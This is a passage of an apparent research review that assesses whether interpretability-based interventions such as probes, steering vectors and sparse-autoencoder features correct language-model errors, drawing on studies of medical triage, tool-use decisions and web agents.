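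They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour. This is convincing for trained edits, because training can produce the right answers by changing any of many parts of a network. It is less convincing for an intervention that researchers derive from an explanation before seeing any results, such as switching off a particular unit. An older paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), makes the more modest point that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary or the best one to edit.

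### Correcting missed hazards in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether information inside language models could be used to correct their mistakes in medical triage. The models had to identify which of 400 patient messages and notes contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign.

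Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, a model designed to route its computation through 33,732 named concepts, flagged 51 (35%). Yet a linear probe on Qwen's activations distinguished hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues infer that Qwen represents the hazards almost perfectly but often fails to use that information in its answers.

The experiments tested four ways of correcting missed hazards. The first set 20 concepts associated with detecting hazards to fixed values in Steerling. The second used a sparse autoencoder trained on layer 14 of Qwen and raised 20 hazard-related features to their average strength on detected hazards, or to twice that. The other two added a direction to Qwen's activations at layer 22 or layer 23, equal to the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards.

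| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, chosen concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
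| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The second row gives a reason not to take the 17 corrections in Steerling as a sign that the chosen concepts matter. The concepts were on average slightly more active on detected hazards than on missed ones, so suppressing them should, if anything, have caused more misses.

Suppression may only have randomly changed which hazards Steerling flagged. If a model flags a random 36% of hazards each time, a second run will catch 36% of those the first run missed and lose 64% of those it caught. Suppressing random concepts caught 31% of the missed hazards and lost 62% of the caught ones. Basu and colleagues generated the original replies with random sampling, so some of these changes could have happened without any intervention.

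Raising the features in Qwen changed none of the verdicts on hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the features may also have been poor. They trained the autoencoder on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 features. About 1,455 features were active at a time, so the autoencoder did little to reduce the activations to a few readable parts. The experiment also did not check, as *Legible Failures* did, that the intervention could change any answer.

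The push at layer 23 worked best, but Basu and colleagues computed its direction from the same hazards they tested it on. They also ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction corrected 3 misses but lost 9 detections, a net loss of 6, while the computed direction had a net gain of 10, so the direction probably matters.

More seriously, they don't report how the push changed Qwen's judgments of benign cases. A push that made Qwen flag more cases of every kind would also correct many misses and undo few detections. If it made Qwen flag 24% of the 216 benign cases that Qwen had judged correctly, the 19 corrections would come with about 52 new false alarms.

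### What the probe could have learned

The study describes a 53-point gap between Qwen's knowledge and its actions, but that figure comes from subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC. Qwen flagged 45% of hazards and left 84% of benign cases unflagged, which is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.65. Comparing the two AUROCs gives a gap of about 33 points.

The probe also predicts hazards rather than Qwen's errors, and it may do so partly by recognising where a case came from. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A probe that only recognised physician-written cases would flag 92% of the hazardous cases and 27% of the benign ones, for an AUROC of 0.83.

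The real probe did better than that, so it must have used something else too. But its AUROC was already 0.96 at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing, so much of the signal is probably in the wording of the messages. Training and testing the probe on written cases alone would remove the clue about where the cases came from.

The count of misses is also doubtful. A program counted a hazard as detected only if the reply contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so "Contact the patient's healthcare provider" didn't count. A more lenient program raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%, which suggests that about 40 of its 79 misses were adequate replies. Basu and colleagues argue that the strict matching doesn't bias the results of the interventions, because they used the same program before and after. But if a push only changed "contact the provider" to "call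 your doctor", the program would count that as a correction.

The Steerling result still holds, because the chosen concepts did no better than random ones under the same scoring. The study also shows that an accurate probe doesn't guarantee a reliable way to correct the model. It doesn't support its subtitle's claim that mechanistic methods "cannot correct language model errors", because none of the four interventions began with an explanation of why a model missed a hazard. Basu and colleagues chose the concepts, features and directions because they were correlated with hazards or detections, so the failures are evidence against relying on such correlations.

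### Controls for a correction

The comparison with random concepts was the most informative part of the Steerling experiment. Li and Li (2026) use this control much more thoroughly in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*. They study models that must choose between calling a tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. They targeted 87 cases in which Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have declined. A classifier decided when to intervene by adding a direction to the activations.

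This corrected 38 of the 87 errors. Li and Li also tried 59 random directions of equal size, and none corrected more than 8. If the chosen direction were no better than a random one, it would have only a 1 in 60 chance of coming first. Using many random directions matters because their effects vary a lot. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, ten random directions gained 25 correct decisions on average, but one of them gained 50, compared with 79 for the chosen direction. *Can LLMs Debug Robots by Editing Their Weights?* (2026) reports that one edit raised a robot's success rate from 86.4% to 90.7%, while a random edit of matched size gave no improvement. This is encouraging, but the comparison used only one random edit.

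The chosen directions for two other models failed the same control. On Llama 3.1 8B, 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. On Mistral 7B, the chosen direction added 12 correct decisions, but random directions added 29 on average.

A correction method also has to leave correct answers unchanged. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, Li and Li's method intervened on 200 errors, correcting 107 and turning another 46 into different errors. It also intervened on 93 correct decisions and broke 52, leaving a net gain of 55. On Qwen3-8B, the method broke none of 211 correct decisions, but the classifier had triggered an intervention on only six of them, so this is weak evidence that the intervention itself is harmless.

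Researchers should also predict the direction of the change before they intervene. Reversing the push on Mistral gained 19 correct decisions, more than the push itself did, which no sensible explanation of the error would predict. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that adding a direction that detects a concept can systematically suppress that concept. If researchers predict only that the answer will change, a change in either direction confirms the prediction. A prediction of the exact new answer is less likely to be right by luck, especially when there are many possible answers.

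The correction must also work on errors that researchers didn't use to develop it, preferably including some from a slightly different setting. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied Qwen2.5-7B as it operated live websites. The model had to choose from a list of available actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. Often it tried to use a search box that didn't exist. A push along a probe's direction corrected 85% of these errors and broke 7% of valid actions. When the researchers changed the list from a data format called JSON to a numbered list, the same push corrected only 58%. The direction evidently depended partly on the format. (A "corrected" action here is one that exists on the page, whether or not it helps with the task.)

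A repair can work on new problems and barely affect a model's other abilities without supporting the explanation behind it. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for the word at which a wrong solution to a maths problem departs from a right one. They then found the components that promote the better word and trained only those. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on new problems rose from 41.1% to 52.5%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge. But when they let the same training change any component, accuracy rose to 53.2%. The two versions were also within about a percentage point of each other in the other three models.

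So the choice of components explains little of the improvement. The choice of word seems to matter more. In all four models, training on the decisive word worked better than training on the first word where the two solutions differed. This is some evidence about where in the solution the error happens, but it doesn't show where in the network it happens.

### A good repair with an unknown cause

The main experiment in *Legible Failures* passes most of these tests. Each prompt pairs six nouns with six action words, adds some distracting text, and ends with a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. The pairs are new every time, so the model can't answer from memory. When a model answers wrongly, a probe can sometimes still read the right action from the model's activations.

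Ravulapalli and colleagues used the probe's reading to correct the model. If h is the activation at the end of the question, they replaced it with

h_new = h + 0.5 · ‖h‖ · u,

where u has length 1 and points from the average activation for the model's answer towards the average for the probe's answer. If the two answers agree, nothing changes. The direction therefore comes with a specific prediction about which action the model should now choose.

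On prompts not used to fit the probe, accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. Pythia-1.4B improved most, from 32.3% to 75.2%. Depending on the model, the push corrected 10% to 67% of errors, while a random push of equal size corrected 2% to 18%. Between 64% and 97% of right answers stayed right after the push, depending on the model.

This repair counts against any general claim that information found by a probe can't be used to correct a model. But it doesn't explain why the model failed to use that information. The push supplies an answer, much as adding to a logit does, and it could work whatever caused the error. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested one possible cause, that the output becomes less sensitive to the relevant direction when the model fails. They found no drop in sensitivity and leave the cause open.

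Li and Li's successful repair has a similar limitation. On Qwen3-8B, the internal push corrected 38 errors, while adjusting only the scores of the four possible actions corrected 37. The internal push sent fewer cases to another wrong action (14 compared with 21), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Passing the random control shows that the direction of the push matters, but not that the push reverses whatever caused the error.

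*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites a benchmark in which prompting and further training were often better than interpretability methods at changing a model's behaviour.

### True explanations that don't lead to a repair

A failed correction doesn't show that an explanation is false. The network may lack the fact it needs, such as a birthday missing from its training data, or researchers may intervene in a place that has little effect on the answer. When Ravulapalli and colleagues based their intervention on the right answer instead of the probe's reading, it still corrected only 18% of the errors of one model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, so even an accurate probe couldn't have done much better there. Basu and colleagues didn't measure this kind of upper limit, so their weak results at layers 22 and 23 could partly reflect the choice of layer.

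An explanation can also be true but too general to suggest a repair. Aghzal and colleagues disrupted the model's activations for the list of available actions, which made it less likely to invent a search box. Restoring the original activations at one layer raised that probability by up to 0.36, while doing the same for the task description raised it by less than 0.02. The list therefore contributes to the error, but the result doesn't show which property of the list matters or how to change it. They also tried many combinations of attention heads and MLPs, and the best corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions.

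Even a precise explanation may identify a part that the network needs for other computations. The feature that made Llama multiply too early presumably also helps it multiply when it should. Silencing that feature permanently would probably break many correct calculations, so a practical repair would need an error predictor to identify when to silence it.
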